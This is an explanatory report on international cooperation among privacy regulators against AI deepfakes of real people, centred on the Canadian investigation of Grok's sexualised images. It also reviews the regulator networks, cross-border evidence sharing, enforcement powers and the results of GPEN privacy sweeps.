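# How Privacy Regulators Act Together Against AI-Generated Images of Real People

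## Likeness harms and the regulators who act together on them

Privacy regulators are the public bodies that enforce a country's or region's data protection law. They often work together because the companies they supervise operate in many countries. They may check many websites or apps in the same week with the same questions (a sweep), publish their shared expectations of companies (a joint statement), or run one inquiry into one company and share the evidence (a joint investigation). Most of this work is not based on a treaty, and the informal networks that organise it cannot fine companies or bind their own members.

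These regulators have recently turned their attention to AI systems that make realistic pictures of real people. Such pictures can cause likeness harm, which is harm done to a real, identifiable person by an image, video or voice clip that depicts them without their consent. This harm usually comes from a deepfake, which is realistic media made or altered by AI that appears to show a real person.

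### The harms, and how a photo becomes one

Most of the regulators' attention has gone to non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a person, real or computer-generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. This abuse once required an intimate picture, but a nudification tool can now make a nude or sexualised image from an ordinary photo of a clothed person. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated the chatbot Grok under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy act for businesses. Its report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), lists consequences for victims that include damage to reputation and mental health, lost jobs, and sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish the images.

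When the person depicted is a child, consent is irrelevant, and the risks include grooming. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated more than 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days around New Year 2026. The Canadian investigators cited that figure but took no position on the exact volume.

A defamatory deepfake, such as a fabricated video of a teacher shouting a slur, harms its subject because viewers believe it, so a prompt and convincing correction can undo part of the harm. A sexual deepfake humiliates its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake, so a label that reads "made with AI" does little for the victim.

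Impersonation harms the person deceived as well as the person copied, as when a scammer clones a voice to ask a relative for money or a fake doctor sells pills in a video. The 61 authorities that signed the Global Privacy Assembly's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) named intimate imagery and defamatory depictions and expressed special concern for children. They did not mention impersonation, which has to fall under their phrase "other harmful content".

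A user can make one of these images by uploading a photo and typing a one-sentence instruction to an image model. The developer has trained the model on a vast number of captioned pictures, from which it learned statistical links between words and visual patterns. Software converts the photo and the instruction into numbers. In a common design, the model then starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided at each step by the photo and the instruction. The parts of the photo that the instruction doesn't change, usually the face and hair, stay nearly intact. The model fills in the rest with what is likely given its training pictures, so a nudified image shows the person's real face on a body the model generated.

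Ordinary users want a retouched portrait to look like them, but the same fidelity to the face makes the person in an abusive image recognisable. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI, the developer of Grok, introduced an image model in July 2025 that kept the edited face closer to the original. In December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the social network X, including other users' pictures, and a wave of sexualised images of women and children followed.

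### Why a picture is a privacy regulator's business

A privacy regulator takes complaints, opens investigations (sometimes on its own initiative), publishes guidance and, in most places, can impose penalties. It oversees how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Police, courts and other agencies decide whether a picture is obscene, libellous or fraudulent.

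An ordinary photo of a recognisable face is plainly personal data. A generated picture is a harder case, because much of what it shows is true of nobody. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned that a deepfake appears to be about a specific individual, and so counts as that individual's personal information even when the content is inaccurate. One could argue that an invented body is not information about the person at all, but the Office's reasoning seems right. Data protection law has long covered false records about people, which is why people can demand their correction, and it would be strange to protect people less when a picture of them is more false.

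The test is whether someone can recognise the person. A generated face that matches nobody falls outside the regulator's remit, and a loose resemblance is arguable. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has much the same effect, since it covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

A company handles personal data when it takes in a photo, when it generates a picture from it and when it publishes the result, so privacy regulators can act before anybody posts the picture. Whether the company or the user who typed the instruction is responsible for that handling is a separate dispute.

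### The informal networks

The Global Privacy Assembly is the oldest and largest of the networks. Data protection commissioners first met in 1979 under a longer name, and the body adopted its present name in 2019, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *International Partnerships* (2022). IAPP, the privacy profession's association, counted more than 130 member authorities in 2026, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) reports over 140 from more than 90 countries. The Assembly also admits sub-national bodies, such as most of Canada's provincial commissioners, but only national authorities vote.

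Members of the Global Privacy Assembly meet in closed session each autumn to adopt resolutions and elect their leaders. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, chaired the Assembly in 2026, and the Philippine privacy commission ran its secretariat, as Dufresne noted in the Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026). Deepfakes were among the subjects at the November 2026 conference in Brussels, but Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) highlighted two other areas for resolutions, privacy-enhancing technologies and the use of AI with children's data in education.

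The Assembly's enforcement work happens in its International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group, which has been permanent since 2019. Regulators from Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway share the chair, and Guernsey's office has served as secretariat since January 2025. The group's main tool is the closed enforcement session, a private meeting in which members discuss a current problem and look for colleagues who want to act on it. The group itself does not investigate anyone. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025) lists TikTok and ChatGPT among the past subjects of these sessions. Members also keep a map of cases with cross-border effects and a cooperation handbook that dates from 2015. The group coordinated the 61-authority statement on AI-generated imagery.

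The Global Privacy Enforcement Network, or GPEN, is for the staff who handle cases. It grew out of a 2007 recommendation in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, asked its member countries to foster an informal network of privacy enforcers, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Specialised networks*. Eleven authorities founded it on 10 March 2010, according to *Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN)* by UODO, Poland's regulator. *International privacy networks*, a page by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, puts its current size at about 75 authorities from 54 countries. Most of these authorities also belong to the Assembly. Staff hold regular calls and an annual workshop, and since 2013 they have run the sweeps, which the Canadian office devised.

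Online safety regulators, who supervise what platforms host and how they manage the risks, have a younger network. Four of them founded the Global Online Safety Regulators Network in November 2022, as Hendrix (2024) reported in *Global Online Safety Regulators Network Issues Three-Year Strategic Plan*. It now has nine members, from the UK, Australia, Fiji, France, Ireland, South Korea, Slovakia, South Africa and the Netherlands. Candidates must have online safety duties in law, independence from political and commercial interference, and a commitment to human rights, according to *Global Online Safety Regulators Network*, a page by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that took the chair for 2026. More than thirty observers also attend, including INTERPOL and the Internet Watch Foundation.

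Members of the Global Online Safety Regulators Network discussed intimate image abuse and deepfakes in a 2025 policy session, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In countries such as the UK, France and Ireland, the same deepfake can therefore come before both a privacy regulator that belongs to the Assembly and an online safety regulator that belongs to this newer network.

The Assembly is informal but organised, with rules of procedure, contested elections, membership fees and, since 2026, a subcommittee for financial audit. It has no legal power over its members or over companies. A member that votes for a resolution takes on no duty that a court would enforce, and a member that dislikes a joint statement can decline to sign it. The United States Federal Trade Commission, which helps manage GPEN, is not among the 61 signatories to the joint statement on AI-generated imagery. Neither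 is Australia's federal privacy regulator, although the commissioners of the state of Queensland are.

### The European exception

The European Data Protection Board is made up of the heads of the EU's national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Unlike a voluntary network of regulators, it was established by the GDPR and can make decisions that bind its members.

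When a company's conduct affects people in several EU countries, the authority in the country where the company has its main European base takes the lead and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the Board votes on the dispute, and the lead authority must decide the case in line with the result. Urgent cases have a separate procedure. The Board's decisions bind the regulators, but the regulators impose any fines on companies.

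National authorities rarely push a dispute that far. They recorded 414 cross-border cases in 2025 and reached 572 final decisions under the shared procedure, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary. The Board adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it takes as a sign of growing consensus. That may be right, but regulators also have a reason to settle a dispute themselves when they know the Board can settle it for them. The informal networks have no body that can settle disputes between their members.

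### How evidence crosses a border, and what stops it

Canada's privacy commissioner must keep confidential what the office learns in its work, apart from exceptions listed by Parliament. If a regulator in London wants an AI company's internal records held by an investigator in Ottawa, the relevant exception is section 23.1 of the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), which has several conditions.

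The recipient must be a foreign body with functions like the commissioner's, or one responsible for policing conduct substantially similar to a breach of the Canadian act. The information must be relevant to an investigation of such conduct, or the commissioner must need to disclose it to get useful information in return. The two offices must already have a written arrangement that limits the material to what is necessary, confines its use to the original purpose, and forbids the recipient to pass it on without the commissioner's express consent.

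The written arrangement is usually a memorandum of understanding, which need not be legally binding. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Canada had such memoranda by June 2022 with regulators in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland, Romania, Uruguay and Dubai's financial centre. Some arrangements cover a whole group, such as the Assembly's for enforcement cooperation and another among members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum. GPEN members must sign a memorandum before they can use its secure platform, run by the Federal Trade Commission, to alert each other to investigations.

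According to the same 2022 briefing, only 16 of the Assembly's more than 130 members participated in its arrangement, and only 12 of 75 participated in the GPEN platform. Most pairs of regulators could therefore contact each other through the networks but had no legal channel for sharing confidential files, unless they had made their own arrangement.

Even once the paperwork exists, a regulator that receives Canadian evidence for a privacy inquiry cannot pass it to the police or an online safety regulator without first asking the Canadian authorities. That matters for likeness harms, where the same image may be a privacy breach, a crime and a failure of content moderation. Europe has a similar gap internally. Alongside *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, the EDPB called for a legal basis for sharing information between different kinds of regulator. The 61 signatories promised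 to exchange information on their approaches only so far as "such sharing is consistent with applicable laws".

Cooperation is easier inside the EU because the GDPR requires national authorities to help one another and to answer requests for help within a month.

### What each regulator can do alone

A network has no powers, so any force a joint action has comes from its members' own laws. The table lists the main ones: the GDPR, the UK's version of it, Canada's federal act, Australia's Privacy Act, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act and Brazil's General Data Protection Law. "Block" here means forbidding a company to process personal data, which can amount to switching off an image generator.

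| Jurisdiction | Maximum fine | Power to order changes | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, by enforcement notice | Yes, a ban on processing |
| European Union (national authorities) | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes | Yes, a temporary or permanent ban on processing |
| Canada (federal) | None | No, recommendations only | No |
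| Australia | The greatest of A$50 million, three times the gain, or 30% of turnover during the breach; a court decides | Yes, by a determination that a court can enforce | Only through a court injunction |
| South Korea | 3% of total turnover under the 2023 reform | Yes | Yes, a suspension of processing |
| Brazil | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infringement | Yes | Yes, a suspension or ban on processing |

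These are maximums, and actual fines are usually far lower. South Korean legislators have since taken up a 10% maximum for the most serious breaches. The differences in regulators' powers matter more than the figures. A British or Korean regulator can issue a fine itself, while an Australian one has to persuade a judge to impose it. Brazil's maximum is small for a large technology company, so the power to suspend processing is probably the stronger threat there.

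Canada is the exception because its federal office cannot make orders or impose penalties, even though it co-chairs the Assembly's enforcement group and invented the sweep. Dufresne has asked for both powers, and repeated the request in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Until Parliament grants them, the commissioner can negotiate a compliance agreement or take a company to the Federal Court, which can order it to change its practices. Some provincial regulators have stronger powers, and Quebec's can impose large penalties. When the federal office recommended that X Corp. and xAI suspend Grok's image tool until they could prove its safeguards, the companies replied that a suspension was not warranted, and the office could not order one.

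## How to tell whether joint action changed a company's conduct

X Corp. and xAI answered the Canadian regulator with a refusal, which did nothing for the people in the pictures. Regulators who act together can easily count the authorities that signed a letter or the apps they checked, but those numbers measure effort. Judging the effect requires knowing what the company did afterwards and whether it would have done the same without the joint action.

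### Five levels of response

A scale from 0 to 4 makes companies' responses comparable.

| Level | The company's response | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A dated request, and no reply or change after a reasonable time |
| 1 | A reply | The reply itself, or a regulator's dated account of it |
| 2 | A promise | A commitment specific enough for outsiders to notice if the company breaks it |
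| 3 | A visible change | Records of the product or its rules before and after, such as saved pages, notices to developers or test results |
| 4 | A lasting change checked by an outsider | A repeat test, months or years later, by someone who does not rely on the company's word |

Every score needs a date because a company can undo a change. A new rule is weaker evidence than new behaviour, because an app store can publish a rule and still sell apps that break it, and the developer of an image generator can ban nudification in its terms while the model still produces such images. For an image generator, the outside check would mean repeating the same instructions on photos of consenting adults.

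Regulators' own accounts of success are often hard to verify. *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (Kastlová, 2026) presents a survey of 18 privacy authorities that the European Data Protection Board commissioned. In it, the UK regulator reported that cooperation had led companies to withdraw privacy-invasive products from the market. A withdrawal would be a visible change, but without the product's name and a date, outsiders cannot check whether the product stayed off the market or why the company withdrew it.

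### Tracing the cause

The first step is to check the order of events, because regulators cannot have caused a change that a company made before it heard from them. Regulators may contact a company privately before they publish a statement, so the publication date can mislead. In the Grok case, a researcher would compare the date of each restriction xAI introduced with the dates when regulators contacted it privately and publicly. A long delay between contact and change doesn't rule out influence, but it leaves more time for other causes.

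If a company changes its product only in the countries whose regulators took part, their involvement is a likely reason. A worldwide change is harder to interpret because many companies prefer to run one version of a product everywhere.

The company's stated reason for a change is worth recording, but it may be self-serving. A company facing lawsuits may present the change as its own idea, and one that wants a regulator's goodwill may give the regulator too much credit.

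The hardest part is usually separating the effect of joint action from the effects of other pressures. Reporters, courts, app stores, advertisers and new laws may all push a company the same way in the same month. So may a single regulator that can impose a large fine, and that regulator has often signed the joint letter too. In *GPEN* (2015), Colin Bennett, a political scientist who studies privacy regulation, observed that most joint actions began when one or two authorities decided to act, did the legal and technical work, and then looked for support abroad. If he is right, one should ask what the other signatories added to what the lead authority could have achieved alone.

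### The dispute over regulator networks

Scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about what informal networks of regulators can achieve. Anne-Marie Slaughter, the best-known optimist, argues in *A New World Order* (2004) that networks bring national rules closer together, improve compliance with international agreements and deepen cooperation. Officials in a network have only soft power over one another, such as information and persuasion, but an official who is convinced can go home and use the hard power of national law.

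Much of Slaughter's evidence comes from Kal Raustiala, who studied networks of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators. Raustiala found that strong regulators export their rules to weaker ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, trained hundreds of foreign officials and signed cooperation memoranda with their agencies. When a foreign agency lacked the legal powers to match the American system, the Commission generally asked it to seek new legislation. Raustiala also found that networks strengthen weaker agencies until they can meet obligations they previously could not.

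Slaughter concedes that networks differ too much for anyone to support these claims systematically, and that she generalises from clusters of examples. It is also unclear how far the network led foreign agencies to copy the American model, since many were building a regulatory system from scratch and were already looking for one to copy.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier gave the main reply, summarised in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). National regulators answer to legislators, courts and industries at home, so they disagree whenever a common standard would burden some countries more than others. Diplomats can settle such a dispute by offering a concession on another subject, but a banking regulator has nothing to offer outside banking. Network members therefore weaken the standard or accept the one that powerful states prefer. Later, a regulator under pressure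 at home may stop applying it, and the network cannot make that regulator comply.

Verdier's main example is the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets standards for how much capital banks must hold. Capital levels rose in the early 1990s, but banks gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply the standards more loosely, and the Committee could do little about it. Verdier grants that networks work well where interests converge, as when regulators in developed markets pursue securities fraud together.

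*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks by arguing that states also break treaties, so networks should be judged by whether they fail more often than the alternatives. It adds that helping willing parties coordinate is useful, but concedes that the financial networks had done almost nothing in the crisis then under way.

*Coordination and Conflict* (Ahdieh, 2015) sets out the payoffs of a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters who pursue a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who settles for a hare gets 1, whatever the other does, and a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets −1. If *p* is the chance that the other hunter will join, pursuing the stag has the higher expected payoff only when 4*p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, so *p* must exceed 40%. A small privacy regulator considering a case against a global platform faces a similar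 choice. If it acts alone, it may use up its budget and achieve nothing. Regular calls and meetings can raise its confidence that others will join.

Critics of networks accept this but think that most real disputes are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so more confidence in one's partners doesn't help. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country might see its interests this way. Ahdieh replies that many conflicts fall between these cases. Countries may each want a different common rule and still prefer any common rule to none, and then a network can help them settle on one. That seems right, but it defends networks only where every member wants a common rule.

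### What is known about privacy networks

Studies of privacy regulators don't fully support either camp. Bennett judged in 2015 that GPEN had so far been more a network for mutual learning than for enforcement. He listed legal and financial barriers, as well as authorities' reluctance to let others take the credit and their need to be seen dealing with complaints at home. *Data protection authority perspectives on the impact of data protection reform* (Barnard-Wills, Pauner Chulvi and de Hert, 2016) reports interviews with 27 representatives of European authorities, held during the GDPR negotiations. The officials wanted to coordinate with their peers but remain free to choose their own strategies and methods.

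Kloza and Galetta, reporting on an EU-funded project that ran from 2013 to 2015, found that cooperation between privacy authorities was still too undeveloped to protect people effectively across borders. In *Revisiting “The Governance of Privacy”* (2018), Bennett and Raab thought that the world's commissioners might only slowly be gaining the capacity and legitimacy to shape policy as the OECD does.

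The most recent figures suggest that the pace of cooperation is still slow. Half of the authorities in Kastlová's survey reported at most one instance of formal enforcement cooperation in the past five years with an authority outside the European Economic Area or its equivalent. The UK and Canada were far more active than the rest. The authorities most often blamed legal barriers, such as limits on sharing confidential files, followed by a lack of staff and money. These obstacles differ from the ones Verdier describes, and legislators could remove them. But a regulator is unlikely to admit in a questionnaire that it treated a local company leniently.

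These studies all examine how regulators deal with one another, and none measures what companies did as a result. A network could meet Slaughter's standard for success, with its members sharing methods and adopting similar laws, without changing how companies behave.

Sweeps, joint statements and joint investigations can still test some of the scholars' predictions. If Slaughter and Raustiala are right, less experienced authorities should open their own cases after working with stronger ones, and companies should change most where a participating regulator can fine them or ban their processing. If Verdier is right, regulators should agree easily about conduct that every country condemns, such as making sexual images of children, and use vaguer language where a clear rule would hurt a company at home. Authorities in a company's home country should tend not to take part, and companies' improvements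 should fade once they get less attention. Only repeat checks can show whether improvements fade, which is one reason to reserve the top of the scale for changes that an outsider has tested.

### The 2014 letter to app stores

On 9 December 2014, 23 privacy authorities published an open letter to Apple, Google, Samsung, Microsoft, Nokia, BlackBerry and Amazon. A GPEN sweep that year had found many apps that appeared to collect personal information without a privacy policy. The authorities noted that most stores let developers link to a privacy policy but did not seem to require it (NZ Privacy Commissioner, *Joint open letter to app marketplaces*, 2014). They wanted every store to require the link for apps that collect personal data, so that people could read the policy before downloading. They set no deadline, threatened no penalty and did not ask for a reply.

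The Canadian and Hong Kong commissioners drafted the letter and others then signed it, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DPAs demand transparency from app developers* (2014). This fits Bennett's observation about lead authorities. No American authority signed, although four of the seven companies were American. Authorities from Canada, Finland and South Korea, the home countries of BlackBerry, Nokia and Samsung, did sign. Their signing counts slightly against Verdier's prediction, but signing a letter with no penalty attached has few drawbacks for a regulator.

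Google acted first, warning developers worldwide in February 2017 that it would hide or remove apps that broke its user data policy, mostly by lacking a privacy policy (The Next Web, *Millions of apps could soon be purged from Google Play Store*, 2017). From 15 March, developers whose apps handled personal or sensitive data had to post a policy both in the store and in the app (Amundsen Davis, *Google Mandates Play Store and In-App Privacy Policies*). The law firm Womble Carlyle reported in *Heads Up App Developers* (2017) that Google began removing apps that day. This is very close to what the authorities had requested. Google later extended the rule to all apps, and an update to Vitaldevara's *Launching Data safety in Play Console* (2021) gives 20 July 2022 as the final deadline.

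Apple's history is less clear. It changed its guidelines in June 2018 and from 3 October refused any new app or update without a privacy policy, according to the notice in Mondaq's *Apple to Require Apps on Its App Store to Have Privacy Policies* (2018). Apps that collected user information already needed one, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Apple Imposes Privacy Policy Requirement for All Apps Operating on Its Platform* (2018). However, the link on an app's store page was optional until October, according to MacStories' *Privacy Policies Will Be Required for All Apps and Updates* (2018). Both accounts can be true if Apple required the policy but not the link. In that case, Apple did not fully meet the authorities' request until almost four years after the letter.

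Google and Apple both reached level 3, a visible change, and their rules have lasted. Level 4 would also need an outsider's count of apps after the rules took effect, but the best available count was made before then. ZwillGen's *GPEN Sweep Finds Mixed News for Children’s Online Privacy* reports that the Federal Trade Commission found that the share of children's apps with a link to a privacy policy before download rose from 20% in 2012 to 45% in 2015. Possible reasons included stricter American rules on children's data and Apple's requirement of a link in its "Kids" category. The practice was therefore spreading before either store imposed a general rule. There is too little public evidence to score the other five stores.

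The case that the letter caused these changes is weak. Google began enforcing its rule 27 months after the letter, and Apple's new guideline came 42 months after it, which is a long time for a change that mostly made an optional field compulsory. Both companies applied their rules across their stores, so comparing countries does not help identify the cause. Google justified its rule by the need for transparency with users, and Apple's notice presented the requirement as part of its app review process.

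California had also obtained commitments from app stores earlier. On 22 February 2012, Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Research In Motion agreed to the California Attorney General's *Joint Statement of Principles* (2012). Of the 30 most downloaded apps, 22 had no privacy policy, according to ZwillGen's *Leading Mobile App Platforms Sign Privacy Agreement with California AG* (2012). The companies promised to add an optional field where developers could link to a policy or paste its text. This agreement was not legally binding either, but the Attorney General, Kamala Harris, could enforce a state law that she interpreted as requiring policies from apps that collect Californians' data. She later sent notices to developers who had no policy, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Notifies Mobile App Developers of Non-Compliance* mentions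 fines of up to $2,500 for each download.

The California agreement probably explains why most stores already had a place for the link when the 23 authorities wrote to them. It does not explain why Google and Apple later made the link compulsory, since they had left it optional for years after the agreement.

The GDPR is a better explanation for Apple's change. The law took effect in May 2018, backed by large fines, and Apple changed its guidelines the next month. *Apple Will Require All Apps to Have a Privacy Policy* (Segarra, 2018) linked the decision to the new law and to data breaches at other technology companies. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits the dates far better than an explanation based on the letter. Google enforced its rule 14 months before the GDPR took effect. It may have been preparing for the law, whose text was final in 2016, or clearing neglected apps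 out of its store. The letter may also have contributed a little.

Samsung and Nokia would be a better test of the letter's effect, because they received it but had not signed the California agreement. If either made links compulsory in 2015 or 2016, before Google's crackdown and well before the GDPR took effect, that would be stronger evidence that the letter influenced companies.

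## Sweeps: checking many services in the same week

The letter to the app stores followed a week-long sweep in May 2014, in which 26 privacy authorities downloaded 1,211 apps and noted the privacy information each one gave its users. Members of GPEN have run many such sweeps since 2013, each on a chosen theme. A sweep costs little and requires no special powers or agreement on sharing evidence, because the officials look only at what the public can see.

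### How a sweep runs

One or more authorities coordinate the sweep and turn its theme into a questionnaire. In 2024 the theme was website design that manipulates users, and the Canadian office worked out the questions with the other participants. They started from an OECD classification and took advice from Cristiana Teixeira Santos, a law and technology scholar at Utrecht University (GPEN, 2024). An official must be able to answer each question by using the service, for example by counting the clicks needed to reach the privacy policy.

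Each authority picks its own services, usually in sectors that already concern it, so the services checked are not a random sample. GPEN (2017) describes a sweep on users' control over their data in which nine authorities looked at travel, nine at retail and only one at social media. Two authorities may check the same service, so the totals can overstate the number of distinct services.

During the week, the officials (known as sweepers) act like ordinary customers. They open the site or app, create an account, read the privacy policy, look for the settings and record what they find on a shared form. In 2013 they spent a few minutes on each service, according to PCPD's *Global Results from the first GPEN Internet Privacy Sweep* (2013), a notice from Hong Kong's privacy regulator. By the 2025 sweep, they spent around 30 minutes on each, according to GPEN (2026). At that rate, checking 876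 services took about 440 hours, or an average of roughly two working days for each of the 27 authorities. Small offices can therefore take part, and Guernsey's checked 35 services, according to ODPA's *2025 global privacy sweep examined websites and apps used by children*.

The coordinators then pool the answers into a report. Authorities may skip questions, so each percentage covers only the services whose regulator answered that question. GPEN (2015) warns against combining figures with different denominators. The reports name the participating authorities but not the services they checked. GPEN also stresses that a sweep is not an investigation and cannot establish that a company broke the law.

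Each authority decides what to do with its own findings, and may publish examples, write to companies, issue guidance or open a case. After the first sweep, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published specific examples to help the public understand the results (*Global Internet sweep finds significant privacy policy shortcomings*, 2013). The next year, it wrote to the companies it planned to name, a week before publishing its findings (*From APP-laudable to dis-APP-ointing*, 2014).

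### The main sweeps since 2013

The early sweeps mostly looked at what companies told their users. In the 2014 sweep, only 15% of apps clearly explained their privacy practices, according to Inside Privacy's *Global app review finds 85% of apps have privacy shortcomings*. Two years later the authorities examined connected devices, such as fitness trackers and smart TVs. They also sent questions to some manufacturers, and 57% of the companies gave a timely, adequate and clear response, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Results of the 2016 Global Privacy Enforcement Network Sweep* (2016).

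In 2018 and 2019 the authorities stopped checking services and asked organisations to describe their own practices. GPEN (2018) received substantive answers from 356 of 667 organisations, and some authorities took those answers at face value. A year later, only 258 of 1,145 organisations answered, including just 31 of the 659 contacted by two of the authorities. GPEN (2019) suggested that many organisations might have feared enforcement or known they fell short of the law, so the worst performers were probably missing from the results. An AI company asked about its safeguards would have the same reasons not to answer, so a sweep of image generators should test the products themselves.

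| Year | Theme | Authorities | What they checked | A main finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Privacy policies | 19 | 2,186 websites and apps | 23% had no privacy policy | PCPD |
| 2014 | Mobile apps | 26 | 1,211 apps | 15% clearly explained their privacy practices | Inside Privacy |
| 2015 | Children's privacy | 29 | 1,494 websites and apps | 67% collected personal data | GPEN |
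| 2016 | Connected devices | 25 | 314 devices | 59% did not adequately explain how they handled data | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| 2017 | Users' control over data | 24 | 455 websites and apps | 51% did not specify who would receive the data | GPEN |
| 2018 | Internal privacy management | 18 | 667 organisations, 356 replies | About half of those that replied had a working internal privacy policy | GPEN |
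| 2019 | Data breaches | 16 | 1,145 organisations, 258 replies | Over 30% of those that replied ran no self-assessments or audits | GPEN |
| 2024 | Deceptive design | 26 | 1,010 websites and apps | 97% used at least one deceptive pattern | GPEN |
| 2025 | Children's privacy | 27 | 876 websites and apps | Sweepers would not be comfortable with a child using 41% | GPEN |

### Deceptive design in 2024

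Between 29 January and 2 February 2024, the privacy authorities checked 899 websites and 111 apps for deceptive design patterns, meaning interface choices that steer users into decisions against their interests. In the same week, 27 consumer protection authorities from the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network checked services that sell subscriptions.

The privacy questionnaire covered five patterns. Sweepers found complex language, meaning a privacy policy over 3,000 words long or hard to understand, in 89% of policies. They measured the other patterns mainly by interaction, meaning a single task such as answering a cookie prompt or finding the policy. Interface interference, found in 43% of interactions, favours one answer visually, for instance by placing a bold "accept" button above a faint alternative or preselecting the less private option. Obstruction (39%) puts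 extra steps between users and what they want to do. Forced action (21%) makes users hand over more personal data than the service needs. Nagging (14%) repeats a request until users give in.

GPEN reported that 97% of services used at least one of these patterns. Much of that figure comes from long or difficult privacy policies, and GPEN concedes that legal requirements can make them longer. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that companies set out to manipulate people. The consumer authorities found at least one possible pattern in nearly 76% of 642 sites and apps, according to beSpacific's *Results of Review of Use of Dark Patterns Affecting Subscription Services, Privacy*. They examined different services for a different purpose, and the rate probably depends heavily on what officials count as a pattern.

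The results on accounts are more useful because they concern faults that a company can fix and an outsider can recheck. Sweepers could not find a way to delete their account in 55% of cases, or a way to log out in 16%. About 29% of services used emotional language to discourage deletion, such as telling users it would be a shame to see them go, and 9% demanded more personal data to close an account than to open one.

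GPEN acknowledged that its method would miss some patterns. Officials who visit a service briefly and look only at the screen cannot detect nagging that builds up over time or an algorithm that steers users' choices. A sweep of image generators would have a similar problem, because users cannot see the filters that block abusive requests, and only repeated trials can show how well those filters work.

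### Children's services in 2015 and 2025

The best before-and-after evidence comes from the May 2015 sweep of children's services and its repeat from 3 to 7 November 2025. Both covered services made for children and general services popular with them. The figures below come from GPEN's report on the repeat and from the GPEN (2015) summary table.

| Measure | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible way to delete an account | 29% | 64% |
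| Some form of age check | 15% | 45% |
| Could redirect the child to another site or app | 58% | 47% |
| Required a name | 29% | 41% |
| Required a phone number | 12% | 18% |
| Collected photos or videos, required or optional | 23% | 45% |
| Said it might share data with third parties | 51% | 85% |
| Sweepers uncomfortable with a child using it | 41% | 41% |

Deletion seems to have improved most. The progress on age checks is less impressive, because most services that enforced an age limit only asked users to state their age. Sweepers said they got past the checks in 72% of cases, but that percentage is based on 641 cases, and only 397 services had any age check. Some sweepers may have counted a missing check as one they had got past.

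The growth in photo and video collection matters because a stored picture of a child could be used to make a deepfake. Most of the growth was in optional uploads, and the share of services that required a photo or video fell from 9% to 5%. The increase in third-party sharing is harder to interpret. GPEN thought that services might have come to rely more on third parties, but the sweepers were reading privacy policies, so companies may only have become more open about sharing they already did. The 2025 figure is also a share of the services with a privacy policy, which makes the comparison less exact.

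The two sweeps examined different samples. Sixteen authorities took part in both, but each made a new selection of services. The 2025 questionnaire was also more detailed, and "comfort" is a personal judgement that officials may make more strictly now than a decade ago. Because the services were not selected at random, a calculation of sampling error offers little reassurance that the 35-point difference in the deletion figures is real. If both samples had been random, chance could explain a difference of only about four percentage points.

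The 2024 sweep shows how much the choice of services and questions can affect the results. Sweepers found the option to delete an account in 45% of cases that year, while in 2025 they rated the deletion process accessible on 64% of children's services. GPEN called the two results consistent, which is hard to reconcile with a 19-point gap. A gap that size in under two years suggests that part of the improvement since 2015 may also come from changes in method.

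Even if the improvement is real, it is unclear how much of it the 2015 sweep caused, because there was no control group of similar services that regulators left alone. The GDPR is a strong alternative explanation, since it took effect between the two sweeps and gave people a right to have their data erased. A better design would keep a confidential list of the services in the first sweep, check them again, and compare them with similar services that no regulator had contacted. If the contacted services improved more, that would suggest the sweep and its follow-up caused some of the improvement.

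### What named companies changed

The clearest effects come from Canada, where the regulator published examples and wrote to individual companies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported that after the 2013 sweep, the restaurant chain A&W expanded its privacy policy from 110 words to just under 1,600. Bell Media, a broadcaster, repaired a broken link to its privacy officer's email address. Both are visible changes, level 3 on the scale, although a longer policy isn't always better.

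The 2014 sweep produced less. The maker of the word game *Guess the Emoji* committed to "positive changes" after the Canadian office raised its concerns. That commitment is too vague for an outsider to check, so it counts as a reply (level 1).

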